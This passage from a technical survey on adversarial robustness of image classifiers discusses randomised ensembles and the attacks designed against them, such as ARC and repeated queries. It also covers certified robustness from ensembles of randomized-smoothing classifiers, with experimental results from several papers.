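Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that transfer makes it very difficult to make P large enough relative to the members' risks. Suppose two members each have a risk of 0.5, and a single change can fool both on 90% of the images where an attacker can fool member 1. P is then at most 0.05, and choosing between the members with equal probability gives a risk of at least 0.475. The defender would have to train, store and maintain a second network to reduce the risk by at most 2.5 percentage points.

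A defender who estimates P by attacking each member separately and measuring how often the changes fool the others will tend to overestimate both P and the benefit of drawing at random. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer between digit classifiers this way, designing each change against a single network. A low transfer rate does not rule out a different change that fools both classifiers, and an attacker who knows all the members will search for one.

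## How randomised ensembles fare against attacks designed for them

The risk formulas for a random draw assume an attacker who always finds the worst allowed change. Real attacks have to search for it, usually by following gradients, and randomness can disrupt the search without removing the adversarial examples. A randomised defence can therefore score well in tests and still fail against a better attack.

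### One noisy gradient or the average of many

When a network adds random noise, a projected gradient attack gets a different gradient each time it runs the network. If the average gradient has size 1 for every pixel value and the noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 10, a single gradient has the right sign for only 54% of the values. The shifts in the wrong direction cancel most of those in the right direction, so a step raises a roughly linear loss by only 8% of the possible amount. If the attacker averages the gradients from 100 draws of the noise, the error's standard deviation falls to 1. The average then has the right sign for 84% of the values, and the step achieves 68% of the possible rise. With 10,000 draws, practically every sign is right.

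The attacker's problem is

maximise over allowed δ: average over draws r of L( f_r(x + δ), y )

where f_r is the network that results from draw r. The gradient of this average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it by sampling. Researchers call the method expectation over transformation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, point out that an attack with many steps can simply make a new draw at each step, which spreads the averaging over the whole run.

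In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) credit Athalye, Carlini and Wagner with showing in 2018 that random gradients can give a false sense of security. The three corrected for this and similar effects and defeated most of the defences proposed at the time. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen more, although most of the papers proposing those defences had used adaptive attacks.

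One early defence applied random transformations to each image before classifying it. Its designers wrote that randomness helped especially against attacks with many steps, but a later attack overcame the defence by applying the same transformations during its search. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) recounts this case. It also cites a 2022 paper by Gao and colleagues on random pre-processing for the broader point that randomness does little for many defences in the white-box setting.

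Averaging the gradient over a model's random draws does not always give an attacker a useful direction. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) studies networks whose weights are drawn at random from a learned distribution. It proves that the average gradient is zero in an idealised limit with unlimited data, so attacks that follow it fail in that limit. An attack that uses no gradients might still find adversarial examples.

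### Random Self-Ensemble

*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) describes a defence that adds Gaussian noise before every convolutional layer of a network, during both training and inference. The defence runs the network several times on each input and averages the class probabilities, so it resembles a smoothed classifier with noise in its inner layers too. One stated purpose of the noise was to disrupt attacks that use gradients.

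Training with noise also makes the network less sensitive. For small σ, it adds a penalty of about σ²/2 times the total curvature of the loss, which favours networks whose loss changes smoothly. The network needs to be trained with the noise. When Liu, Cheng and colleagues added noise only after training, the network classified just 20% or so of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

Their main test used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the change δ that minimises

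‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ)

where g is large while the classifier is still right. Raising c makes the attack care more about causing an error and less about keeping the change small. They adjusted the attack to take account of the noise, and reported these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | c = 0.01 | c = 0.03 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 8.9% | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| Best earlier defence tested | 75.1% | 47.9% | 20.7% | 13.5% |
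| Random Self-Ensemble | 90.0% | 86.1% | 67.2% | 34.8% |

The 86% at c = 0.03 became the headline result, but c does not set a perturbation budget. When c is small, the attack may return a tiny change that fails even when a somewhat larger one would have worked. In a separate comparison at fixed ℓ∞ budgets, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training did slightly better than Random Self-Ensemble but took about ten times as long to train.

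Averaging 50 runs was about eight points more accurate than using a single run against weak attacks, but less accurate against strong ones, probably because a single run can still be right when the average is wrong.

Later tests gave much lower figures. *Robust Ensemble Model Training via Random Layer Sampling Against Adversarial Attack* (2020), which proposes a rival defence, reports that Random Self-Ensemble had 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the Carlini-Wagner attack but only 45.8% under a projected gradient attack. Even 45.8% may overstate its robustness, because an undefended network kept 36.4% accuracy under the same attack, whereas undefended networks normally drop to about zero at the standard budgets.

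Adv-BNN, which shares two designers with Random Self-Ensemble, makes the weights random and trains them adversarially. Its paper claims 14 points more accuracy than either Random Self-Ensemble or ordinary adversarial training, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.035 (about 9/255). *Comment on "Adv-BNN"* (2019) repeated the comparison with an attack adjusted for the random weights and better training settings for the ordinary network. Adv-BNN was then no more robust than the ordinary network, and was weaker against large changes. But using the adjusted attack during training as well made the network with random weights the most robust of the three. The original comparison had therefore exaggerated the benefit of random weights, though they may still have helped.

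### A change that the averaged loss misses

Pinot and colleagues, whose 2020 theorem favoured random mixtures, also built a two-member defence. They trained the first member adversarially, and the second only on adversarial examples made for the first. The defence draws the first member about 90% of the time. They tested it with a projected gradient attack on the average loss, which an attacker can compute exactly because there are only two members. It appeared to be about 15 points more robust than a single adversarially trained network.

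Dbouk and Shanbhag found that this attack can miss adversarial examples even with exact gradients. For example, suppose an ensemble picks with equal probability between two linear classifiers. The image is an ℓ2 distance of 0.8 from each classifier's decision boundary, the directions to the two boundaries are at right angles, and the attacker can move the image by up to 1. Moving it by 1 straight towards either boundary crosses that boundary and succeeds half the time. The average gradient points midway between the two directions, so moving the image by 1 along it covers only 0.71 towards each boundary and fools neither classifier.

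The change that fails still has the higher average loss, 0.65 compared with 0.58 (if each classifier's score is its distance from the boundary). A more thorough search for the highest average loss would therefore lead to the same useless change. If the two boundaries lay in opposite directions, the gradients would cancel and the attack might not change the input at all.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's alternative, called ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), considers the members in turn:

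1. Start with the member that the defender is most likely to draw.
2. Estimate the nearest point at which this member's answer would change, treating the network as linear near the current image.
3. Add enough of a shift in that direction to fool this member, then scale the combined change to the allowed length.
4. Keep the new change if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise.
5. Go on to the next most likely member.

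In the example, ARC first moves straight across one classifier's boundary. Trying to fool the other classifier as well would mean no longer fooling the first, so the expected accuracy stays at 50%, the correct value. For deep networks, ARC repeats the cycle many times in small steps, because the linear estimate is accurate only near the current input.

For linear two-class members that all classify an image correctly, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that ARC lowers the expected accuracy whenever any allowed change can. It may still miss the worst change, and the proof does not cover deep networks. In practice, ARC was much stronger than the averaged attack. The table gives robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet:

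| Dataset | One adversarially trained network | Two-member defence, averaged attack | Two-member defence, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

Giving the averaged attack ten random starting points did not help. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 actually rose slightly, to 63.0%.

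The CIFAR-10 result is about what one would expect if the second member contributes nothing. An attacker who cannot fool the first member on an image can fool the second and succeed on the 10% of queries that use it. The defence then keeps 90% of the first member's 45.7% accuracy, or 41.1%, close to the 40.7% measured under ARC. Under ARC, accuracy was highest when the defender always used the first member. The two-member theorem also shows that some other odds always do at least as well as 90 to 10, so the apparent advantage of those odds was a sign that the earlier attack was too weak. Zhang and colleagues independently defeated the same defence in 2022.

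ARC also showed that measuring transfer one member at a time can overstate an ensemble's robustness. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network classified about 87% of images correctly when the change targeted one of the others, and almost none when the change targeted itself. If an attacker could use only those changes, choosing among the networks with equal probability would keep accuracy at about 58%. The averaged attack reduced it to 43.4% and ARC to 14.9%, so each of ARC's changes fooled, on average, more than two and a half of the three networks.

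### Training members for the draw

The failure of one defence does not show that every randomised ensemble must fail. A year later, Dbouk and Shanbhag proposed BARRE, short for Boosting Algorithm for Robust Randomized Ensembles, to train members for a random draw. The first member is an ordinary adversarially trained network. Each later one starts as a copy of the previous member and trains as follows:

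1. Attack the whole current ensemble, including the new member.
2. Train only the new member on the altered images.
3. After every ten passes through the training set, recalculate the odds of drawing each member.

Including the new member in the attack keeps it reasonably robust, unlike the second member of Pinot and colleagues' defence.

Under ARC at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, BARRE was more robust than a single adversarially trained network for all three designs tested. The table also shows results for randomised ensembles whose members Dbouk and Shanbhag trained separately from different random starts, with five members for ResNet-20 and MobileNetV1 and four for ResNet-18.

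| Network design | One network | Draw from separately trained members | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 42.0% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.2% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 48.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |

Training the networks separately gave between 70% and 91% of BARRE's improvement, so most of the benefit came simply from having several robust networks. If five networks each had ResNet-20's risk of 0.58, choosing one at random could in theory reduce the risk to as little as 0.12. BARRE reduced it only to 0.53, which suggests that the same change to an input still often fools several networks.

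BARRE's main advantage is that it needs little computation to classify each image. Dbouk and Shanbhag compared it with an averaged ensemble trained by MRBoost, a method designed for averaging. With four members each, the two ensembles' robust accuracies were within about 0.1 percentage points of each other for all three network designs. For ResNet-18, BARRE needed 1.1 billion arithmetic operations per image, while the averaged ensemble needed 4.4 billion. However, the averaged ensemble's accuracy on unaltered images was between 0.6 and 1.5 percentage points higher.

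A defender could instead spend the extra computation on one larger network, which Dbouk and Shanbhag found worked about as well as MRBoost's averaged ensemble. A randomised ensemble of five small ResNet-20s trained with BARRE was slightly more robust than one MobileNetV1 and used about a quarter of the computation per query, but it was nearly three percentage points less accurate on unaltered images.

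BARRE saves computation only when answering queries. The defender still has to store every member, and each step of the attack used in training runs all the current members. With ten-step attacks, training five members takes about 14 times as much computation as training one, not counting the recalculation of the odds. All these results come from the group that designed both the defence and the attack, and a stronger attack could lower them. Large single networks have since become far more robust, so BARRE is useful mainly where computation per query is tightly limited.

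### Attackers who can try again

BARRE's figures assume one attempt per image. Lucas and colleagues study the attacker who resubmits an image until one attempt succeeds, for example to get a prohibited picture past a filter. If a classifier is right on a share p of independent draws, then

chance of at least one error in N attempts = 1 − p^N

If the classifier gets an image wrong on 5% of draws, an attacker who submits that image 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, and 100 attempts raise the chance to 99.4%. The attacker needs no further gradients and only has to see whether each attempt worked.

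An attacker with unlimited attempts can pick a change that fools a single member of a randomised ensemble and repeat it until the defender draws that member. In the earlier notation for two members, the risk becomes P + b + s₁ + s₂, the share of images on which the attacker can fool at least one of them. This is never lower than the worse member's risk, whereas the risk from a single attempt was never higher.

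Lucas and colleagues tested how repeated attempts affect the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier. They ran 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image through the base classifier and grouped the answers into votes. They compared this with a version that adds the same fixed noise patterns to every image. The two versions were about equally accurate on one attempt, but only the random version lost accuracy over repeated attempts, even when each vote used 100 copies. The test images had no adversarial changes, so the loss came entirely from images whose votes were already close, and an attacker could deliberately make more votes close.

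A vote over more draws is the most direct remedy. Suppose that 40% of draws give the same wrong answer and the rest are right. A vote over 101 draws is wrong about 2% of the time, which still gives the attacker about a one-in-three chance of success over 20 attempts. With 1,001 draws, the chance is negligible, but each answer takes 1,001 runs of the network. For a randomised ensemble with five equally likely members, the defender might as well run all five and take their vote. A change then works if and only if it fools at least three members, but the defender loses the saving in computation that justified the random draw.

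The defender could instead fix the randomness, so that the same image always gets the same answer. Lucas and colleagues did this with a public random seed. On the smoothed classifier, a projected gradient attack that used the fixed noise was no more successful than one against fresh noise, as long as each vote used at least about five noisy copies. A defence that cleans noisy images with an energy-based model, which scores how natural an image looks, gave nearly identical results with fixed and fresh randomness. However, fixing the noise invalidates the certificate, which requires fresh noise, and a better attack might exploit the fixed patterns.

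Fixing the noise did reduce the robustness of DiffPure, which adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed pattern, 83% with two alternating patterns, and back to the fresh-noise level with three. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising. The recovery with only three patterns also raises doubts about the 88%, because an attacker who knows all three could average over them.

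The defender could also fix the draw for each image by computing it from a secret key and the exact pixel values. Resubmitting an image would then gain the attacker nothing. But changing one pixel value by one brightness step would produce a new draw while leaving the rest of the adversarial change the same. The defence would also depend on keeping the key secret.

Limits on queries have to be very strict. If 5% of draws are wrong, an attacker has a 14% chance of success in three attempts. At an error rate of 1%, the defender can allow ten attempts and keep the chance below 10%. Such limits would block many legitimate users, and a group of attackers could spread their attempts across several accounts.

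Lucas and colleagues advise defenders to avoid randomness wherever they can. Their evidence is strong for defences that add noise and then vote or denoise, which are easy to make deterministic. They did not test ensembles of separately trained networks, and BARRE's results and the theory of random draws both show that randomness can help against a single attempt. The advice against randomness is most persuasive when an attacker can easily try again and needs only one success.

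### A randomised defence from 2026

Researchers continue to combine noise with other protections. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) introduce HyCAS in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*. HyCAS makes fresh random draws inside the network during both training and use, and limits how strongly each block of layers can magnify a change to its input. They report up to 7.3% higher certified accuracy than earlier methods on chest X-rays and up to 3.1% higher robust accuracy on images of skin lesions.

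HyCAS's certified results are weaker than those of systems with pre-trained denoisers. HyCAS certifies 55.6% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 71.1% for Carlini and colleagues' 2022 system. The certificate relies on the claim that the whole network magnifies a change at most twofold. A twofold limit on each block does not guarantee this, since two blocks in a row could magnify a change fourfold.

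The gain in robust accuracy is small compared with the measurement error that an unsuitable attack can cause. In the ℓ∞ tests above, the averaged attack made the two-member defence's robust accuracy look 14 to 20 points too high. Dhar and colleagues themselves note that attacks which average over internal noise have often defeated randomised defences that lack certificates.

### What a sound evaluation includes

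These cases suggest several requirements for testing a randomised defence:

- **Budget:** Fix the largest allowed change, and report accuracy at that size.
- **Attack:** Average gradients over enough draws that using more no longer lowers accuracy. For an ensemble, also run an attack such as ARC that targets the expected error directly.
- **Baseline:** Compare the ensemble with its best single member, trained with equal care and tested under an equally strong attack.
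- **Odds:** Choose the odds of drawing each member under the strongest attack available.
- **Repetition:** Report accuracy after 20 or 100 attempts as well as after one.
- **Deterministic version:** Test the defence with its randomness fixed, and investigate any large difference.

A deterministic version also lets researchers check gradient attacks against brute force, which Lucas and colleagues do with a method called Subspace Grid-sweep. They pick one to six directions in image space, test a grid of points within the budget along those directions, and run a projected gradient attack restricted to the same directions. If the grid contains errors that the gradient attack misses, the gradients are probably misleading.

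They tried it on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that other researchers had already defeated. On an undefended network, a gradient attack with 20 starting points found every image that any of the methods could alter successfully. On the defended network, it found 91% of such images and the grid found 95%. With a single starting point, the gradient attack found only 63%. A mismatch between the grid and the gradient attack is an early warning that takes little compute to obtain. Finding no mismatch would not prove that a defence is robust, because the grid searches only six directions in a space with 3,072.

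## Combining noise-robust classifiers into an ensemble

A smoothed classifier classifies an image by a vote over thousands of noisy copies of it. A defender with several noise-robust networks can use them all in that vote, either by picking one network at random to classify each copy, or by running every network on every copy and averaging their scores to decide that copy's vote.

Suppose that, for one noisy copy of an image, three ensemble members give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and "dog" the remainder. A member drawn at random predicts "cat" two times out of three. The average probability of "cat" is 0.63, so the averaged ensemble always predicts "cat" on that copy. The certified radius depends on how one-sided the vote is, so the two methods can give quite different guarantees.

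### Drawing a member for each noisy copy

If the defender draws each of k members equally often, the probability of the right class is the mean of the members' own probabilities:

pA = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k) / k

Cohen and colleagues' certificate still holds, because its proof also works when chance decides the answer to each copy, as long as the odds of the draw stay fixed. With pB set to 1 − pA, as in their procedure, the radius is σ Φ⁻¹(pA). Above one half, the curve of Φ⁻¹ bends upwards, so its value at the mean of several probabilities is never higher than the mean of its values. If every member gives the right class more than half of the votes, the draw therefore cannot certify a larger radius than the members' average. These invented cases use σ = 0.5:

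| Members' probabilities for the right class | Members' own radii | Average of the radii | Radius of the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.42 and 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.99 and 0.60 | 1.16 and 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 0.95 and 0.30 | 0.82 and none | 0.41 | 0.16 |

In the last row, the second member gets the image wrong on its own but the mixture is still right, which is the main benefit of drawing. Suppose the members' results are reversed on a second image. Each member alone certifies one of the two images at a radius of 0.82, while the mixture certifies both, but only at 0.16. Drawing therefore raises certified accuracy at small radii and lowers it at large ones.

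The guarantee would be weaker if the defender drew one member per query and used it for the whole vote. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.60, the right answer would be certain only within 0.13, the weaker member's radius. Between 0.13 and 1.16, the defender could count on a right answer only half the time.

The limit on the radius depends on setting pB to 1 − pA. Suppose two members each give the right class 60% of the votes, but one gives the rest to "dog" and the other to "truck". In the mixture, each wrong class gets 20%. A defender who estimated the runner-up's share separately could certify a radius of 0.27 for the mixture, about twice the 0.13 for either member alone.

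### Averaging the members' scores

Averaging can do better because it reduces the effect of the noise before each answer counts. The margin is the score of the right class minus that of its closest rival. Suppose that, over the noisy copies of one image, each member's margin varies around a mean m with standard deviation s, and that any two members' margins have correlation ρ. The averaged margin has the same mean, but its variance falls to

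s² · ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/k )

With two classes and margins that follow a bell curve, the right class wins a copy with probability Φ(m divided by the standard deviation), so the certified radius is σ times that ratio. Averaging therefore multiplies the radius by

1 / √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/k )

For example, if m = s, ρ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, one network classifies 84% of the copies correctly and has a radius of 0.50. An average of ten classifies 91% correctly and has a radius of 0.67, about 35% larger. Even with infinitely many members, the radius would be only 41% larger than a single network's, because averaging does not remove the variation that the members share. Drawing one member for each copy instead of averaging would leave the radius at 0.50.

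Averaging also makes wrong answers more consistent. If m is −0.5s, a single network is right on 31% of the copies, while the average of ten networks is right on only 25%.

The gain has a geometric explanation if the margins are nearly linear around the image. Noise then changes each margin in proportion to its gradient, and the correlation between two members equals the cosine of the angle between their gradients, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. When the gradients point in different directions, their average is shorter than each of them, so an attacker has to move the image further to bring the averaged margin to zero.

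Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, derived the same variance formula for any number of classes. They split each network's scores into the answer to the clean image, which varies between training runs, and the effect of the noise. Each part has its own correlation between networks, and averaging the networks reduces the variance of both parts. Once the networks are trained, only the noise part varies between noisy copies of an image. Averaging the clean-image part makes the ensemble less likely to perform badly because of one unlucky training run.

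They checked these assumptions on 50 small networks with the same design but different random starts, using 1,000 noisy copies of each of 100 images. The model fitted very well at σ = 0.25 and fairly well at σ = 1.0, where the assumption that scores respond linearly to noise begins to fail. For one randomly chosen image, it predicted that going from one network to 50 would raise the expected certified radius by 191%, while using 50 times as many noisy copies with a single network would raise it by only 28%, because extra copies make the estimate of the vote share more precise without changing the share itself.

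Over a whole test set, the gain is much smaller. The next table compares the simple two-class formula at ρ = 0.5 with the rise in average certified radius that Horváth and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, using small networks trained with Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.25:

| Members | Two-class formula, ρ = 0.5 | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 12% |
| 5 | 29% | 15% |
| 10 | 35% | 18% |
| 50 | 40% | 19% |

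Both columns level off after about ten members. The measured rise is roughly half as large, partly because some images are already close to the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify. The networks may also be more correlated than assumed in the illustration.

### How much do ensembles gain?

In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, Horváth and colleagues averaged ten 110-layer networks that differed only in their random initialisation. The table shows results at σ = 0.5 on 500 test images. SmoothAdv is Salman and colleagues' adversarial training method for smoothed classifiers.

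| Training | Members | Average certified radius | Clean | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 1 | 0.535 | 65.8% | 42.2% | 22.0% | 10.8% |
| Gaussian augmentation | 10 | 0.648 | 69.0% | 49.8% | 29.8% | 15.0% |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.708 | 63.2% | 48.8% | 36.0% | 22.4% |
| Consistency | 10 | 0.756 | 65.0% | 49.4% | 38.6% | 26.2% |
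| SmoothAdv | 1 | 0.707 | 52.6% | 46.0% | 37.2% | 28.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 10 | 0.730 | 52.4% | 45.8% | 38.8% | 30.4% |

Ensembling raised the average radius by 21% for Gaussian augmentation, 7% for consistency regularisation and 3% for SmoothAdv. Horváth and colleagues give an overall range of 5% to 21%, but SmoothAdv's gain is below that range here and at σ = 1.0, where an ensemble of ten networks gained only 1%. Consistency regularisation and SmoothAdv already train a single network to give consistent predictions under noise, so they leave less variation for averaging to remove.

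Using a better training loss can improve robustness more than adding members to the ensemble, and with less computation. One network trained with consistency regularisation had a larger average certified radius than an ensemble of ten trained with Gaussian augmentation. The single network took 3.3 hours to train, compared with about 17 hours for the ten, and needed a tenth of the computation to certify.

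On ImageNet, averaging three consistency-trained networks at σ = 1.0 raised certified accuracy from 24.4% to 28.6% at radius 2.0 and from 16.6% to 20.2% at radius 3.0. Ensembling also helped with a non-Gaussian noise distribution, used to certify against changes to a limited number of pixels. Three networks raised the average certified radius from 2.3 pixels to 3.0.

These were record results in 2021, but large pre-trained systems have since overtaken them. The best ImageNet ensemble certified 44.6% of images at radius 1.0, while the larger denoising masked autoencoder reached 64.6% a year later with a single network.

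### Choosing weights

An ensemble can give its members different weights. Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019), in *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, chose the weights that maximised a proven lower bound on the margin, a certificate that does not use random noise. On MNIST and CIFAR, their weighted ensemble was more robust than a plain average of all the available networks and usually had better clean accuracy.

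Liu, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling*, brought learned weights to randomised smoothing. Their method, SWEEN, freezes networks already trained to classify noisy images, then fits one weight per network in minutes by minimising the ordinary classification loss on noisy images. They proved that with enough members, the best weighted ensemble comes within any chosen distance ε of the best possible mixture. The number of members needed can grow like 1/ε⁴, so halving ε could require 16 times as many.

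On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, SWEEN combined six networks of different depths, all trained with Gaussian augmentation. Its average certified radius was 0.680, compared with 0.574 for the best member, and it certified 31.0% of images at radius 1.0, compared with 24.7%. Eight networks of the same depth with different random initialisations did about as well, with an average certified radius of 0.691. Varying the depth therefore seems to add little diversity beyond what random initialisation provides.

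As in Horváth and colleagues' experiments, ensembling helped less when the individual networks were better trained. Training the six networks with MACER, which includes the certified radius in the loss, reduced the ensemble's lead over its best member from 18% to 7%.

Liu and colleagues justify SWEEN partly by showing that, if a smoothed classifier averages class probabilities over the noise instead of counting one answer per noisy copy of the input, smoothing an ensemble gives exactly the weighted average of its smoothed members. This identity cannot explain SWEEN's gain, because an ensemble certified from those averaged probabilities would have no advantage over drawing members at random with the same weights. SWEEN's published figures come from Cohen and colleagues' procedure, which does count one answer per copy. The ensemble therefore averages its members' outputs before each answer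 is counted, which gives the leading class a larger share of the votes.

Horváth and colleagues object that SWEEN does not account for the confidence of its sampling, and so describes average robustness over a distribution of images without certifying individual ones. This is a fair description of SWEEN's theorems, but its experiments do certify individual images, using Cohen and colleagues' algorithm with the weighted ensemble as the base classifier, 100,000 noisy copies of each image and an error probability of 0.1%.

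It is doubtful whether learned weights help when the members are similar. For ten networks at σ = 0.25, Horváth and colleagues tried four ways of combining the answers to each copy:

| Method | Gaussian augmentation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Average of scores | 0.541 | 0.583 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.540 | 0.584 |
| Weighted average of scores | 0.538 | 0.579 |
| Majority vote of the members | 0.529 | 0.574 |

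The figures are average certified radii. Equal weights did slightly better than learned ones, and a majority vote did worst, since it discards each member's confidence. Learned weights make more sense when some members are much weaker than others.

### Training members to differ

Under the variance formula, lowering ρ, the correlation between members, also improves an ensemble. In the two-class illustration, three members with a correlation of 0.3 gain 37%, slightly more than ten members with a correlation of 0.5. The computation needed for certification is proportional to the number of members, so the three would need less than a third as much as the ten.

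In 2021, Yang and colleagues proposed DRT, a training method built on this idea. According to *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022), they derived necessary and sufficient conditions for an ensemble to be certifiably robust, which are that its members have diverse gradients and large confidence margins. Both conditions fit the linear picture, because diverse gradients shorten the average gradient and a larger margin increases the distance to the boundary.

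DRT adds both aims to the training loss, which makes training much more demanding. It takes networks already trained for 150 passes over CIFAR-10 and fine-tunes all of them for another 150. The diversity term also increases memory use because it requires gradients with respect to the input images. This account comes from a paper proposing a competing method, whose base classifier is an ensemble of several output heads.

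Diversity has worked poorly as a defence without certificates. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that early ensembles used heuristics to make their members differ, and that later attacks showed these ensembles to be weak. A certified ensemble avoids the risk of undetected weakness because, if training fails to make the members differ, the vote becomes less one-sided and the certified radius shrinks.

### CEAR's certificates and attack tests

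*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent ensemble that mixes certified and uncertified protection. Its five networks are trained on noisy images, with noise levels that vary up to 50% above or below the base σ. The training labels are a teacher network's class probabilities, flattened by a different amount for each member. When the ensemble answers a query, it adds a little more noise and combines the members' outputs using either a weighted average that favours members with higher certified accuracy or the geometric median. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the members' lists of probabilities, and a single extreme member cannot shift it far.

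The certified results are modest. The table shows the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at any noise level and, for CEAR, with any of its variants:

| System | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One smoothed network, CEAR's tests | 38% | 15% | 6% | 1% |
| SWEEN, CEAR's tests | 46% | 20% | 9% | 4% |
| CEAR | 51% | 25% | 15% | 8% |
| SWEEN with six members, original results | 59.5% | 31.0% | 16.9% | 9.2% |

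CEAR beat both baselines in its own tests, but its results were worse than SWEEN's original ones at all four radii. Those SWEEN results, in the last row, come from six networks of different designs, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that CEAR's baselines were weak. Horváth and colleagues' single consistency-trained network also certified more images than CEAR at radius 1.0 (36.0%).

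Varying the training noise across ensemble members helped at large radii. With σ = 1.0 and the weighted average, it raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 15% to 20%, but at σ = 0.25 it lowered clean accuracy from 79% to 76%. Some members trained on heavier noise than before, so greater diversity may not fully explain the improvement.

CEAR's attack results need more caution. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded on 96.6% of images against one smoothed network, 60.1% against SWEEN and 46.0% against CEAR with the weighted average. The attacks targeted the single network directly, but only one member of each ensemble at a time. An attacker who knows all the members would target them together, which can be far more effective, as Dbouk and Shanbhag's ARC attack showed.

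The extra noise makes the figures even harder to interpret. Sadig and colleagues say that it obfuscates gradients, and they acknowledge that defences relying on this have given a false sense of security. They also ran only three of AutoAttack's four attacks, omitting the one that uses no gradients, which would have been the most useful check for misleading gradients. The 46.0% success rate is therefore a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. CEAR's certificates do not depend on these tests.

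### Counting the computation

Drawing a member for each copy takes no more computation than using one network, whereas averaging runs every member on every copy:

| Method | Network runs for N copies | With N = 100,000 and ten members |
|---|---|---|
| One network | N | 100,000 |
| Random member for each copy | N | 100,000 |
| Average of k members | kN | 1,000,000 |

Picking the likely class takes another 100 copies, so each of SWEEN's six members runs 100,100 times per image, for a total of 600,600 runs. On a graphics card from 2018, Horváth and colleagues took about 30 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image with one 110-layer network and five minutes with ten.

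Averaging can still make better use of a fixed number of runs. In the earlier two-class illustration, 100,000 runs are enough for 100,000 copies if one randomly drawn member classifies each copy, or 10,000 copies if ten members are averaged on each. After allowing for sampling error at 99.9% confidence, the certified radius is about 0.49 with random draws and 0.65 with averaging.

Horváth and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with real networks. They ran a single consistency-trained network on a million noisy copies of each image, which took as many runs as an ensemble of ten networks with 100,000 copies each. The average certified radius was almost equal, at 0.752 for the single network and 0.756 for the ensemble. But the ensemble certified more images at every radius they tested up to 1.75. The averages were close only because a million copies can certify larger radii than 100,000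 can. At radius 2.0, the single network certified 14.6% of images and the ensemble certified none.

Several small networks can also replace one large one. Five 20-layer networks had a slightly larger average radius than one 110-layer network (0.723 against 0.708), with 79% as many weights and about the same certification time. SWEEN's three small networks took 33.9 hours to train with MACER and reached an average radius of 0.727. A 110-layer network took 49.4 hours to reach about the same radius, though Jeong and Shin later measured a smaller one.

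Horváth and colleagues also reduced the computation in two ways that keep the guarantee:

- **Adaptive sampling:** The defender chooses a target radius and tests the image in stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies. The procedure stops as soon as it can certify the target or show that it is probably out of reach. Each stage gets a quarter of the allowed error probability, so that repeated testing doesn't weaken the certificate.
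- **Early agreement:** The members run in order of accuracy. If the first few agree on a copy, the ensemble uses the average of their scores and skips the rest. This rule simply defines another base classifier, so the theorem still applies.

Together, these procedures cut the certification time of ten networks by a factor of 67 at radius 0.25 with σ = 0.25, and by a factor of 12 at radius 1.5 with σ = 0.5. The ensemble was then faster to certify than one network under the standard procedure. But adaptive sampling also speeds up a single network, by a factor of about 35 at radius 0.25, so the ensemble still takes roughly five times as long when both use the faster procedures.

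SWEEN has its own early stopping rule. At σ = 0.25, the rule reduced the runs per image from 600,600 to about 247,000 and the average radius from 0.560 to 0.547. At σ = 1.0 it saved less, because the members were less confident and the ensemble had to run more of them.

### Mixing the three training routes

The ensembles above mostly contain networks trained in the same way. A defender could instead train the members differently, using stability training for some, adversarial training with unlabelled data for others, and pre-training for the rest, in the hope that they have different weaknesses.

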